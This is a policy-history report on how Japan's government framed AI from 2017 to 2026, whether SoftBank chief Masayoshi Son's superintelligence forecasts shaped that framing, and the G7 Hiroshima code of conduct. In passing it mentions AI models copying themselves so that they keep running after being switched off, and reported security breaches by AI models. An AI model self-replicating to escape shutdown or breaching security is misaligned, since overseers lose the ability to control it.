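# Japan's official language on AI and SoftBank's superintelligence forecasts, 2017 to 2026

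## Who speaks for Japan on AI, and how influence on their language can be tested

Japanese governments have presented artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as an answer to labor shortages, weak domestic investment and slow wage growth. Over the same years Masayoshi Son, who runs the Tokyo investment company SoftBank Group, has forecast machines far more intelligent than any person, which he said were decades away in 2017 and two years away by June 2026.

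The two accounts differ in framing, meaning what they say AI is for, what danger it poses and how soon it matters. The official framing changed in 2026, when officials began to discuss serious risks from the most capable models, which they call high-performance AI (*kōseinō AI*). Son had been making his forecasts for years by then, but that timing alone does not show that he influenced the change. To test whether he did, we need to know who changed what, when, and for what stated reason.

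### The government's voices

Three prime ministers, all from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), have led Japan since the current wave of AI began: Fumio Kishida until October 2024, Shigeru Ishiba for the following year, and Sanae Takaichi since October 2025. Their instructions matter more than their speeches because officials have to act on instructions. Kishida's instruction in December 2023 led two months later to the creation of Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which evaluates models for the government. Takaichi announced in December 2025 that Japan would host an international AI summit as early as it could, and officials have been looking for a date since. The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), a set of July slides whose title means "The current state of AI policy", mentions both events.

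The Cabinet Office serves the prime minister and coordinates the other ministries. Its AI policy office wrote those slides and does much of the daily work on AI strategy. Two ministries also speak often about AI. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry is responsible for industrial policy. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications oversees telecommunications and runs the national statistics, including a survey that officials often quote. It found that in 2024 only 26.7% of people in Japan had ever used generative AI, compared with 68.8% in the United States.

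The AI Strategic Headquarters sits above them all. It was created by the AI Promotion Act, Japan's 2025 law on AI research and use. The English text of the law, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), makes the prime minister the chair, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy the deputies, and every other minister a member. Minoru Kiuchi was the first AI minister, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's notice *AI Strategic Headquarters launched with Minoru Kiuchi in charge* (2025). The Prime Minister's Office's *AI Strategic Headquarters* (2025) dates the first meeting, which Ishiba chaired, to 12 September 2025. The Japan Times quoted him there as saying that "AI is very crucial in terms of security", so even under Ishiba labour was not the only official reason for caring about AI.

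Two layers of civil servants work below the ministers. A council of bureau chiefs from every ministry answers to the AI minister, and a committee of section chiefs prepares the council's work. The AI minister also attends the meetings of an expert panel of 16 people from companies, universities and elsewhere. A panel member's views are not the government's, although journalists sometimes treat them that way.

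After a law, a cabinet decision (*kakugi kettei*) is the government statement with the most weight. By long convention every minister must agree to it, and the ministries must then act on it. Article 18 of the Act requires a cabinet decision for the AI Basic Plan, the government's main strategy document. The Headquarters prepares a draft, and the prime minister takes it to the cabinet. Every later change to the plan must follow the same procedure. Although the same ministers sit in both bodies, the cabinet's decision makes the Headquarters' draft the policy of the whole government. The cabinet adopted the second plan on 14 July 2026. The government's December 2025 guidelines on the proper development and use of AI rest only on a decision of the Headquarters.

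A paper from an LDP committee can show where policy is heading, since the party's votes help pass laws, but no ministry has to follow it. A panel member's remark does not commit even the panel.

Advice can become government policy, as the Act itself shows. In December 2024 a government panel recommended a stronger central command over AI policy, a national strategy and a legal framework. The Japan Times (2024) reported that Ishiba told his government at the same meeting to bring a bill to parliament promptly. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it in May 2025, and it came into full force on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office's page about the law, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*. The panel's ideas became government policy only when Ishiba gave his order. Tracing an idea through Japanese policy therefore means noting both when somebody first proposed it and when somebody with authority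 took it up.

### SoftBank and Masayoshi Son

Son founded SoftBank in 1981 as a software wholesaler. SoftBank Group is now a holding company that owns stakes in other technology companies. It controls Arm, the British firm whose chip designs are used in most of the world's smartphones, and is one of the largest investors in OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. It also controls SoftBank Corp., a Japanese mobile phone operator with its own chief executive, which is easy to confuse with the parent. Son has a large financial interest in his forecasts, because his holdings are worth more if other investors and governments come to expect superintelligence soon. That doesn't make him wrong, but it gives him an incentive to promote his forecasts to officials, who have reason to discount them.

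### AGI, ASI and their Japanese names

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The usual Japanese term is *han'yō jinkō chinō* (汎用人工知能). Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far beyond human ability, in Japanese *jinkō chōchinō* (人工超知能), though Japanese speakers often use the English initials. Son has used AGI for AI up to ten times as intelligent as people, and he puts ASI at 10,000 times human intelligence. Neither figure can be checked, because there is no agreed unit of intelligence. But the figures are so peculiar to Son that they can help a historian trace his influence. If "10,000 times" appeared in a ministry paper, there would be little doubt that it came from him.

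The Japanese term for AGI includes the word *han'yō*, meaning "general-purpose", but the shorter phrase *han'yō AI* (汎用AI) can mean either AGI or an ordinary chatbot that handles many kinds of task. The Cabinet Office uses the phrase in the ordinary sense in its July 2026 slides. It contrasts general-purpose AI, which it describes as broad but lacking accuracy and depth in specialist subjects, with "vertical AI", which developers build for one field of work. An AGI would by definition not have that weakness. A count of *han'yō AI* in official documents would therefore include much text unrelated to AGI.

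Article 2 of the law defines AI by its function, as technology that artificially substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement. It sets no level of ability, so the definition could cover both a spam filter and a superintelligence.

### The labour shortage in figures

Japan had 73.26 million people aged 15 to 64 on 1 August 2026, or 59.7% of the population, according to the provisional estimate in the Statistics Bureau of Japan's monthly population report, *人口推計* (2026). The latest final figure, for 1 March, was 73.29 million, down 265,000 from a year earlier. Immigration made the fall smaller, because the number of foreign residents of all ages rose by 257,000 over the same period and most foreign residents are of working age.

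The age tables show that the decline will continue. In March there were 7.8 million people aged 60 to 64, who will leave the working-age group within five years, and only 5.1 million children aged 10 to 14 to replace them. That is a gap of about 2.7 million before counting deaths and migration.

These estimates are based on the 2020 census and are probably a little high. The 2025 census counted 122,972,528 people in Japan, about 246,000 fewer than the Bureau had estimated for the same day. Nippon.com's *Japan Census Highlights Accelerating Population Decline* (2026) reports that the count fell by 3.2 million in five years, the largest drop to date. People aged 65 and over made up a record 29.4%. Japan Today's *Japan elderly population hits fresh high at 29.4%* also covers an alleged overcount of at least 2,000 people by officials in the city of Toyama, which is too small to affect the national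 picture.

The result is a tight job market for employers. In October 2026 unemployment was 2.4%, and there were 119 job openings for every 100 people looking for work, according to the ministry figures in Xinhua's *Japan's jobless rate unchanged at 2.4 pct in Oct* (2026). The number of people in work reached 69 million that month, the most since comparable figures began in 1953, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *就業者6900万人、1953年以降で最多 10月の完全失業率は2.4％で前月と同じ* (2026). Employment can grow while the working-age population shrinks because many people keep working past 65. In a survey by the private research company Teikoku Databank, 53.6% of firms were still short of regular staff in October, close to the record of 53.9% from 2018, as the same site reported in *正社員不足の企業53.6％、10月で5年連続5割超 輸送用機械は69.2％ 帝国データバンク* (2026).

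The shortage is very uneven, though. The site's editor, 春夏冬 (2026), broke down the labour ministry's August figures by occupation in *人手不足の全体像 求人倍率1.18倍の裏で、建設躯体8.25倍・一般事務0.29倍*. Structural construction work had 8.25 openings per applicant and care work had 3.89. General clerical work had only 0.29, or more than three applicants per job.

This complicates the official case for AI. In its slides, the Cabinet Office cites an estimate by the research firm Mizuho Research & Technologies that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could cut working hours by 17.2%, the equivalent of about 12 million workers. It proposes moving the freed labour into occupations that remain short of people. But software that drafts documents frees clerks, and Japan already has too many of them. For AI to relieve the shortage, it would have to lift, drive and build, or the clerks would have to become carers and construction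 workers.

### A test of influence

Son's forecasts could have influenced the words officials use, the dates by which they expect AI to reach some level, the reasons they give for acting, and the measures they take. Words are weak evidence of influence, because officials can pick up "AGI" from any newspaper. A date is stronger evidence, especially an unusual one. A new reason would be a bigger change than either. The government had promoted AI to make up for missing workers, and it would now be promoting or restraining AI because superintelligence was near. Measures take money and political effort, so they are the best sign that officials believe something. But many people usually shape a law or a budget, and it is hard to say which of them got the idea from whom.

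Wherever a change appears, three questions apply.

1. Did it come after the forecast?
2. Did anyone involved credit the forecast?
3. Does some other source explain the change better?

The first question rules out little, because Son has been forecasting since 2017 and practically everything the government has written about generative AI came after one of his predictions. When a forecast came first, the order is evidence of influence only if the forecast and a particular official statement share some detail that was not already in wide circulation. When the official idea is older, the forecast cannot be its source. For example, the census first recorded a fall in Japan's population in 2015, two years before the earliest of these forecasts, so officials did not need Son's predictions to know that workers were becoming scarce.

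Explicit credit is better evidence of influence, though some of it may be only politeness. A minister who praises a large investor's vision at a reception has not necessarily changed anything, and an executive who claims to have persuaded a minister is not a neutral witness. A citation in a policy document, or a minister's explanation to the Diet of why the policy changed, would be much stronger evidence.

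Officials sometimes name other sources of influence. For example, the government plans to roughly double the staff of Japan's AISI, and the Cabinet Office gives Britain's AI Security Institute as the benchmark. Anyone who attributes that expansion to Son would have to explain why the officials responsible cited the British institute.

The test will miss some influence, because a private conversation may leave no written record and people forget where they first heard an idea. Failing the test therefore means that evidence of influence is lacking, but it doesn't rule influence out.

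An invented case shows how timing alone can mislead. Suppose the president of a robot maker, Kitano Denki, tells his shareholders in June that machines will outthink people within five years. In July the cabinet adopts its yearly AI plan, which for the first time warns about systems that outperform human experts. Newspapers attribute the warning to the speech. Drafts released later show that a Cabinet Office official added the warning in March, after a foreign safety institute published alarming test results, which the plan cites in a footnote. The same results had led the president to give his speech. Although the plan came after the speech, the institute's results prompted the warning and account for its content. The five-year date, the only part of the speech that was the president's own, does not appear in the plan.

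The actual dates could lead to the same mistake. Son made his two-year forecast in June 2026, and the cabinet adopted the second Basic Plan on 14 July. A plan that has to satisfy every ministry takes time to write, so much of the text probably existed before he spoke. The government also intends to revise the plan every year for now. If it sticks to July and Son keeps making his predictions in June, each new plan will come out a few weeks after a new forecast, whether or not the forecast influenced it.

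## SoftBank's forecasts from 2017 to 2026

### Thirty years, then ten

In February 2017 Son told the Mobile World Congress, the telecom industry's yearly conference in Barcelona, that computers would exceed human intelligence within 30 years, and that a computer would by then have an IQ 1,000 times the average person's. *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) also quotes his joke that "we will be less than our shoes", because even a pair of sneakers would have more computing power than a person. Son said he had bought Arm the year before to profit from the growth of AI, and he was raising a $100 billion investment fund, the Vision Fund.

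By October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT came out, Masayoshi Son was forecasting much earlier dates. At SoftBank World, the group's yearly conference for business customers in Tokyo, he said that AGI would arrive in less than ten years and ASI in about 20. According to Taylor (2023), in *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish*, he also insisted that AI would be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity by 2030. That claim fits badly with the other two, because ten times all of humanity is a far higher bar than ten times one person, yet he gave it an earlier deadline than AGI. The goldfish in the title refers to people who refused to use AI.

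Son brought forward his forecasts for both AGI and ASI at SoftBank Group's annual shareholders' meeting on 21 June 2024. Robson (2024) reported in *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade* that he now expected AGI in three to five years and ASI in ten. According to Quartz, he added that nobody would need to change how they live if AGI did not greatly outsmart people. His interest was in ASI, and he told the shareholders that he had been born to bring it about and that all his earlier investments were a "warm-up" (Daniel, 2024, *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*).

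### From 2025 to the two-year forecast

Son revised his AGI forecast again on 3 February 2025, at a conference with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He said AGI would come much sooner than in two years and that large Japanese corporations would get it first. Axios' *OpenAI and SoftBank partner to push AGI and agents* (2025) reports that the two men were there to announce a joint venture, SB OpenAI Japan, that would sell an AI system to these corporations.

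Son's main statements on ASI in 2025 set a business goal but gave no new date. Kaohoon International's *SoftBank Vows to Lead 'Artificial Super Intelligence' Revolution With Aggressive Bets* records that he repeated the 10,000-times figure at the June shareholders' meeting. In that year's letter to shareholders, SoftBank Group's *It all began with a photo*, he hoped that SoftBank would become the world's leading "ASI platform provider" within ten years. At a customer event in Tokyo, he predicted that AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks by themselves, would improve on their own and that human programming was coming to an end, according to IEEE ComSoc's *SoftBank's Transformer AI model boosts 5G AI-RAN uplink throughput by 30%*. RTÉ's *Softbank's Son says super AI could win Nobel Prize* (2025) reports that in December he said advanced AI could win the Nobel Prize in Literature and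 could so far surpass people that "we become fish". In 2023 he had compared only people who refused AI to fish.

On 1 June 2026, Son told CNBC that superintelligence was coming "in the next two years", Quartz (2026) reported. When asked at that month's shareholders' meeting about Elon Musk's plan for data centres in orbit, he replied that the next few years would matter far more in AI than what might happen a decade later, according to Fortune (2026).

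### How far the date moved

| Date | Setting | Forecast | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Mobile World Congress, Barcelona | Computers exceed human intelligence within 30 years, with 1,000 times the average IQ | by 2047 |
| October 2023 | SoftBank World, Tokyo | AGI within 10 years | by 2033 |
| October 2023 | SoftBank World, Tokyo | ASI in about 20 years | about 2043 |
| June 2024 | Shareholders' meeting | AGI in three to five years | 2027 to 2029 |
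| June 2024 | Shareholders' meeting | ASI, 10,000 times human intelligence, in 10 years | 2034 |
| February 2025 | Conference with OpenAI, Tokyo | AGI much sooner than in two years | before February 2027 |
| June 2026 | CNBC interview | Superintelligence within two years | by June 2028 |

Over a little more than nine years, the wait Son forecast fell from 30 years to two, so the implied year moved from about 2047 to 2028. Most of that change is recent. His date for ASI moved 15 years earlier in less than three years, from 2043 to 2034 and then to 2028.

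The definitions also changed, so 2047 and 2028 are not quite dates for the same thing. The Barcelona forecast was mainly about machines overtaking people, which is closer to what Son later called AGI, although its IQ figure belongs with ASI. Compared with his AGI dates, the sequence is 2047, 2033, 2027 to 2029, and then some time before February 2027. The predicted date therefore moved about 20 years earlier in eight years. It came much closer whether the Barcelona forecast is compared with his AGI dates or his ASI dates, so new definitions can't account for the change.

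While the Diet was considering the AI Promotion Act in the spring of 2025, Son's public forecast for ASI was still 2034. No official paper from before June 2026 could have taken the 2028 date for superintelligence from his public forecasts.

### The four years he kept to himself

Son also said in the CNBC interview that he had not believed his own ten-year forecast and had privately expected superintelligence in four years. *"超级智能"两年内到来？* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that he was trying to be conservative in 2024 because the shorter forecast would have shocked people.

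Four years from June 2024 and two years from June 2026 are both June 2028. By his own account, then, Son's private date did not change between the two forecasts, although his public date moved by six years.

There are reasons to doubt Son's account. He gave it from memory, when a shorter forecast had become easier to believe, and it fits poorly with what he said publicly in 2024. He told shareholders that year that AGI would arrive between 2027 and 2029. If he privately expected ASI in 2028, he expected the 10,000-fold machine at about the same time as the tenfold one he was publicly forecasting. Perhaps his public dates for both were later than he expected. He may also have had only a vague feeling in 2024 that progress would be faster, and later remembered it as a specific date.

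Whichever is true, the admission should change how people read the dates executives give. Critics usually suspect executives of naming dates that are too early, because excitement attracts money, but Son says he named one that was too late because he wanted to be believed. An outsider who knows only that an executive chose a date to suit the audience can't tell whether it is too early or too late. A new date also isn't good evidence that the executive has learned something, since he may only have decided that the audience is ready for it. If Son gave the four-year figure to a prime minister in one of their private meetings, comparing his public forecasts with official texts would be the wrong way to trace his influence.

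Son's plans are another clue to what he expects. In *CEO Message* (2026), his letter to shareholders of 24 June 2026, he gave no date for ASI, but wrote that he could keep working hard for another 10 or 15 years and that the challenge of his seventies was "bringing ASI to life". He turns 70 in August 2027, so if ASI arrived in 2028, that task would be complete near the start of his seventies.

In the letter, Son also sets a target of increasing SoftBank's net asset value, meaning its shareholdings minus its net debt, from ¥74 trillion to ¥1,000 trillion in the 16 years to 2042, or about 18% a year. By the letter's figures, net asset value grew about 22% a year between 2010 and 2026, so the target implies slower growth after superintelligence arrives than before. Large holdings are harder to multiply than small ones, and a target for shareholders may be cautious for the same reason Son's 2024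 forecast was. Still, the target seems more consistent with expecting a very good market for technology shares than with expecting machines 10,000 times as intelligent as people within two years.

### Why he expects it so soon

In 2026, Son argued that AI models had begun to design their successors. He told CNBC that Altman and OpenAI's engineers had described a model that was designing a future model. He said that other developers' models would do the same and that human engineers would no longer be clever enough to keep up. He predicted that each model would then produce a better one and that the result would be "exponentially smarter than all of us".

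There is good evidence for a weaker version of the first step. OpenAI would not discuss unreleased models when Quartz asked about Son's remark, but its spokesperson pointed to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model announced in February 2026. OpenAI's engineers had used early versions of the model to find faults in its training, manage its deployment and evaluate test results. Anthropic, a rival developer, reported that by May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code it merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before early 2025. It said that no model could yet design and develop its successor without people, but that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". OpenAI reported "early signs" of the same process in a June paper. Models were contributing far more to AI development than they had in 2024, but they were not yet designing their successors by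 themselves.

The second step, from self-design to exponential growth, also assumes that each model is better than the last at improving models, by roughly the same proportion each time. If improvements get harder to find, or if each one needs far more chips and electricity, progress could slow even if it no longer depends on human engineers. In July 2026 Son said that AI would need trillions of dollars of data centres, chips and power plants every year by 2040, 12 years after his date for superintelligence.

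In 2024 Son had described ASI differently, as many models communicating like neurons in a brain, with the whole far more intelligent than any of its parts. The idea is not absurd, since brains are made of neurons that are not intelligent on their own. But the comparison doesn't show how fast AI will progress, so it gives no reason to expect ASI in ten years rather than four or 40. It also doesn't explain how to connect the models, which is the hard part. Neurons form a mind only when they are connected in the right way, and people who join together in large organisations get more done without becoming thousands of times more intelligent.

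### Testing "10,000 times"

Intelligence has no agreed unit, and IQ, the measure Son used in Barcelona, can't express his multiples. IQ tests rank people against each other, with the average set at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, set at 15 points. Somebody who scores 140 is therefore not twice as intelligent as somebody who scores 70. On this scale, the top scorer among eight billion people would reach about 195. A machine with 1,000 times the average would score 100,000, which doesn't correspond to any possible ranking of people.

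Neuron counts fit his fish comparison better. A person has about 86 billion neurons and a zebrafish about 10 million, a ratio of 8,600 to one. But neuron count is also a poor measure of intelligence, since an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person.

The amount of work done would be easier to check. A company could run 10,000 copies of a model that programs as well as one good engineer and get the work of 10,000 engineers, even though no copy would be cleverer than any of them. Son's network of linked models might amount to something like this. If that is what he means, 10,000 times is a modest claim that depends mostly on how many chips a company can buy. He may instead mean that a single mind will understand things 10,000 times better than a person does, but nobody has said how to recognise that.

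If Son's multiples of human intelligence do measure something, his two-year forecast assumes much faster growth than his earlier forecasts, as well as a different date. Going from ten times human intelligence to 10,000 times takes about ten doublings. In 2023 Son allowed ten years between AGI and ASI, which requires one doubling a year. His 2024 dates put them five to seven years apart, which requires a doubling every six to eight months. For the two-year forecast to come true, AI that was already at ten times human intelligence in June 2026 would have to double about every ten weeks, and AI at the human level would have to double about every eight.

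The baseline for Son's multiples has also varied. It was the average person in 2017, all of humanity in 2023, and in 2024 either people in general or, in Daniel's account, the most intelligent person on the planet. Son was even less specific in October 2026, on a podcast made by the investment firm Blackstone. The host reminded him of his forecast of 10,000 times within ten years and asked whether the timetable had sped up. Son answered that however one defined it, AI would without doubt be very intelligent if it became 1,000 times smarter, according to *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The site summarised this as a forecast of 1,000 times within ten years, but in the exchange it printed, the ten years came from the host, and Son neither repeated nor withdrew his two-year date.

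He has also made a forecast that an examiner could test against a list of subjects. In the June interview he said that ChatGPT already knew more than he did in most subjects, and that AI would surpass people in 70 to 80% of subjects within several years, as IT之家's *软银孙正义：OpenAI正用AI设计AI模型* (2026) reported. This is a much weaker claim than his headline one, because a machine 10,000 times as intelligent as a person should not still be behind in a fifth of all subjects.

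Son's definition of ASI in his June 2026 letter, by contrast, contains no number. He wrote that ASI must be guided by wisdom and operate in harmony with human reason and morality. Under that definition, a system that did harm would not count as ASI, however overwhelming its ability, which makes the forecast harder to prove wrong.

### The 2040 figures and the warning in Kyoto

Son gave his longest-range figures at SoftBank's annual event in Tokyo on 14 July 2026. He said that building AI would take almost $5 trillion of investment a year worldwide, and that AI-related industries would account for about 20% of the world's GDP by 2040. *'Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward'* (Ono, 2026) quoted the 20% as an unconditional prediction, but *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted Son as saying that the spending would be "a rounding error" if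 AI revenue reached 20% of GDP. Stanciuc noted that he did not explain how he arrived at the $5 trillion.

An investment of $5 trillion would be too large to call a rounding error, though many industries invest on that scale relative to their revenue. World GDP is now roughly $120 trillion a year, and 20% of that is $24 trillion, so $5 trillion would be about a fifth of the industry's revenue. If the world economy grows by 3% a year until 2040, it would be about a seventh. Both calculations assume that the industry's revenue will reach 20% of world GDP, and an investor would want to know whether it will.

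The cabinet adopted the second AI Basic Plan on the same day, so any resemblance between the plan's view of 2040 and Son's can't have come from this speech.

In Kyoto on 4 October 2026, Son said that superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous" and that countries would have to build enough trust to control the threat together. "We don't have any more luxury of having human fight against human," he said. He appeared beside Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, who was there to launch an international declaration on science. *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bloomberg called the remarks uncharacteristic and connected them with recent security breaches by AI models.

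In Barcelona in 2017, when asked whether intelligent computers might be dangerous, Masayoshi Son answered that AI would be a risk if people misused it and a partner if they used it well. In Kyoto he still said the danger came from the people who control the technology, but the call for governments to cooperate was newer.

Son also didn't want anyone to slow down. The host of the Blackstone podcast told him that OpenAI itself had said the industry had not solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed. Son disagreed and said that technical progress was itself the solution. He compared AI with cars, which became safer when societies made drivers stop at red lights and stay sober. He said people would have to make rules for AI too, and teach AI agents not to misbehave. Road rules developed over decades, but he was allowing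 two years, so the comparison is less reassuring than he intended.

### SoftBank's stake in OpenAI and its debts

By early October 2026, SoftBank had put $64.6 billion into OpenAI and owned about 13% of it, according to Constantin. The $34.6 billion figure in news reports from July leaves out the $30 billion that SoftBank committed for 2026 and finished paying in October. Tangermann (2026) noted in *Softbank CEO Who's Invested $64 Billion in OpenAI Says It's "Blasphemy"* that no other investor has committed as much money. Each $100 billion increase in OpenAI's valuation raises the value of SoftBank's stake by about $13 billion.

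SoftBank borrowed part of the money. The last $10 billion came from the largest sale of high-yield corporate bonds on record. High-yield bonds pay more interest because rating agencies consider the borrower more likely to default. SoftBank also takes out margin loans, which are secured on its shares in Arm and in its mobile operator, SoftBank Corp. If the shares fall far enough, a lender can usually demand more security or sell the shares. SoftBank Group's *ソフトバンクグループレポート 2026* (2026) excludes these loans from the holding company's net debt and subtracts them from the value of its shareholdings instead. Net asset value therefore accounts for the loans, but a reader who looks only at net debt will underestimate how much SoftBank has borrowed.

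SoftBank earned ¥5 trillion in the year to March 2026, the largest profit in Japanese corporate history, with big gains on OpenAI and Arm. Its net asset value was ¥40.1 trillion at the end of that month, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026). For his letter, Son calculated it at ¥74 trillion on 23 June, updating only the exchange rate and the share prices of four listed companies, including Arm. Changes in the exchange rate and in how investors valued those companies had therefore raised it by about 85% in twelve weeks, and could lower it as quickly.

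SoftBank's shares lost roughly 90% of their value within a year of their peak in February 2000, at the end of the dot-com boom, according to The Next Web (2026). The Vision Fund lost $27 billion in the year to March 2022 and $32 billion in the year after. Son nevertheless told shareholders in June 2026 that talk of a bubble was "blasphemy against AI" (AsiaOne, *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son*, 2026). But he also pointed out that electronics and car shares had crashed in 1929 and then risen for most of a century, which implies that investors could lose a great deal of money even if he is right about the technology.

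### Self-interest and the record so far

Son has nearly always had a commercial interest in his forecasts when he made them. He was raising the Vision Fund in 2017. In October 2023, Arm had just listed its shares and he was looking for AI companies to buy. In February 2025, he promised that large Japanese corporations would be the first to get AGI as he launched a venture to supply them with it. When he gave CNBC his two-year date, SoftBank still had billions of dollars to raise for OpenAI. A listener could reasonably give the forecasts no weight as evidence about AI and ask instead what the engineers who build the models think.

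But self-interest does not fully explain Son's forecasts. He has borrowed heavily to back them, which would be foolish if he privately doubted them. The borrowing doesn't prove he is sincere, since the bet could pay off even if superintelligence never came. His 2024 forecast of ten years is harder for his critics to explain. If he really expected superintelligence in four years and only wanted to create excitement, he had good reason to say four. The best reply is that a four-year forecast would have sounded ridiculous in 2024 and attracted no money.

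Son's forecasts have been right in direction. When he predicted AGI within ten years in October 2023, Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, had recently called many of the current models "quite stupid", and Taylor also quoted a neuroscientist who thought human-level AI unlikely "anytime soon". That same month, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, the date Son had given in Barcelona. The same group's survey a year earlier had put that point at 2060.

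Events since then have favoured the people with short timelines. Son's claim in 2025 that human programming was ending sounded like salesmanship, but within a year a leading AI developer's own models were writing four-fifths of its code. Musk had made a bolder forecast in 2023, warning that AI could be "vastly smarter" than any human as early as 2025, which proved too early. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, said in May 2023 that developers were "very close" to machines more intelligent than people, and he was not raising an investment fund. An official who came to take short timelines seriously could therefore have got the idea from someone other than Son.

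It is also easier to predict that AI will progress quickly than to predict when it will reach a given level. Progress has been faster than most people expected, which supports every forecast of fast progress, whether the date given was 2028 or 2038. None of Son's deadlines in the table has passed. The first is February 2027, by which time he predicted large Japanese corporations would be using AGI.

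## The Hiroshima AI Process

In 2023 Japan held the yearly presidency of the G7, a group of seven large democracies whose meetings the European Union also attends. Kishida used the presidency to start the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the members agreed on principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code is a good case for the test of influence because the G7 published it within weeks of Son's October 2023 forecast and it includes dangers that people usually associate with superintelligence.

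### From the summit to the framework

The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out. Kishida proposed the process and the other leaders agreed to it. They were mostly worried about chatbots and image generators that people were already using. A working group would discuss issues from copyright to disinformation, according to AFP's *G7 calls for 'responsible' use of generative AI* (2023).

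The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich democracies, then sent the G7 members a questionnaire and published the answers in *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). The members' main concerns included disinformation, privacy, intellectual property and security. The opportunities they named included higher productivity, better healthcare and help with the climate crisis. The G7's digital ministers repeated both lists in their statement of 7 September 2023, which also included ten draft principles for developers. They called a code of conduct one of the world's most urgent priorities, "given the rapid pace of improvement in these technologies".

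The leaders welcomed the finished principles and code on 30 October. On 1 December, little more than six months after the process began, the ministers adopted a comprehensive framework, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications announced in *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2023). The framework had four elements: the OECD's report, the code, joint projects, and a wider set of principles for everyone who develops or uses AI.

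### The code's eleven actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* applies to "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models, the large general models on which developers build other products. It sets no threshold of size or ability, so it covers each new generation of models and would cover a superintelligence, although neither that word nor "AGI" appears in it.

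Three months earlier, in July 2023, seven American AI companies had made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out these commitments, all of which have a counterpart in the code.

| The code's action (October 2023) | American commitment (July 2023) |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify and reduce risks before and after release, including by red-teaming (having testers attack the system to find its faults) | Red-teaming inside and outside the company |
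| 2. Find and fix vulnerabilities and misuse after release | Rewards for outsiders who report flaws |
| 3. Publish each system's abilities, limits and proper uses | The same |
| 4. Share information about risks and incidents | The same |
| 5. Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk | No separate commitment |
| 6. Protect systems from hackers and insiders, including the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | The same |
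| 7. Help users recognise AI content, for example with watermarks | The same |
| 8. Give priority to research on reducing risks | The same |
| 9. Develop AI for the world's greatest challenges | The same |
| 10. Help develop international technical standards | No separate commitment |
| 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property | No separate commitment |

The gravest risks appear in action 1, which lists seven kinds for developers to consider when they test a system. The list includes the risks that AI might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or attack computer networks, and that it might control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure. Another risk is models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". The rest cover bias and law-breaking, threats to democracy and human rights, and chain reactions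 that could harm "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

A model that could copy itself to other computers might keep running after its developer switched off the original. This is one way people fear losing control of AI, but it would take only good hacking skills, not superintelligence. "Training other models" is vaguer. It could mean an AI building its own successor, which Son gave in 2026 as his reason for expecting superintelligence within two years. It could also mean the ordinary practice of using one model to write training examples for another, which developers were already doing in 2023. The code doesn't specify which one developers should worry about.

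By October 2023, Japan had negotiated and signed a code that included some of the worries people have about superintelligence. But the code gives no dates for any of them, and the largest disaster it describes would affect a city rather than humanity. Developers need to consider the seven risks only "as appropriate", and nobody can penalise them if they don't.

### Where the risk list came from

Much of the list came from the White House document, which has the same entry on weapons, covering their "development, design, acquisition, or use". The code repeats those words but drops the comma after "design", which looks like a copying error. Both texts end their entry on cyberattacks with the same 21 words about possible defensive uses. The American list also includes models' capacity to make copies of themselves or "self-replicate".

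In July, the US government promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". It later wrote, in a text republished as *U.S. Leads Global Efforts in AI Governance and Trust*, that it had "internationalized and expanded on the voluntary commitments" through the Hiroshima process. Inflection AI, one of the seven companies, likewise wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on what companies had agreed at the White House.

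Even earlier, OpenAI had let an outside group test GPT-4 for the ability to self-replicate before releasing the model in March 2023. AI companies therefore helped put this danger into a Japanese-led document by describing what they tested for, but these companies were American developers and did not include SoftBank.

The other members copied the list but also changed it. The American commitments applied only to future models more powerful than those already on sale, such as GPT-4, but the code has no such limit. The negotiators added nuclear weapons, critical infrastructure, democracy and the chain reactions to the list. They also added "training other models", though the published texts don't show which government asked for it.

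European officials also worked on the code's text with the other G7 members, after announcing a plan for a code at a meeting with the Americans on 31 May 2023, according to the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles*. The code repeatedly refers to placing systems "on the market", which is standard wording in EU product law. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared policies more broadly and found that the code built on ones that members already had.

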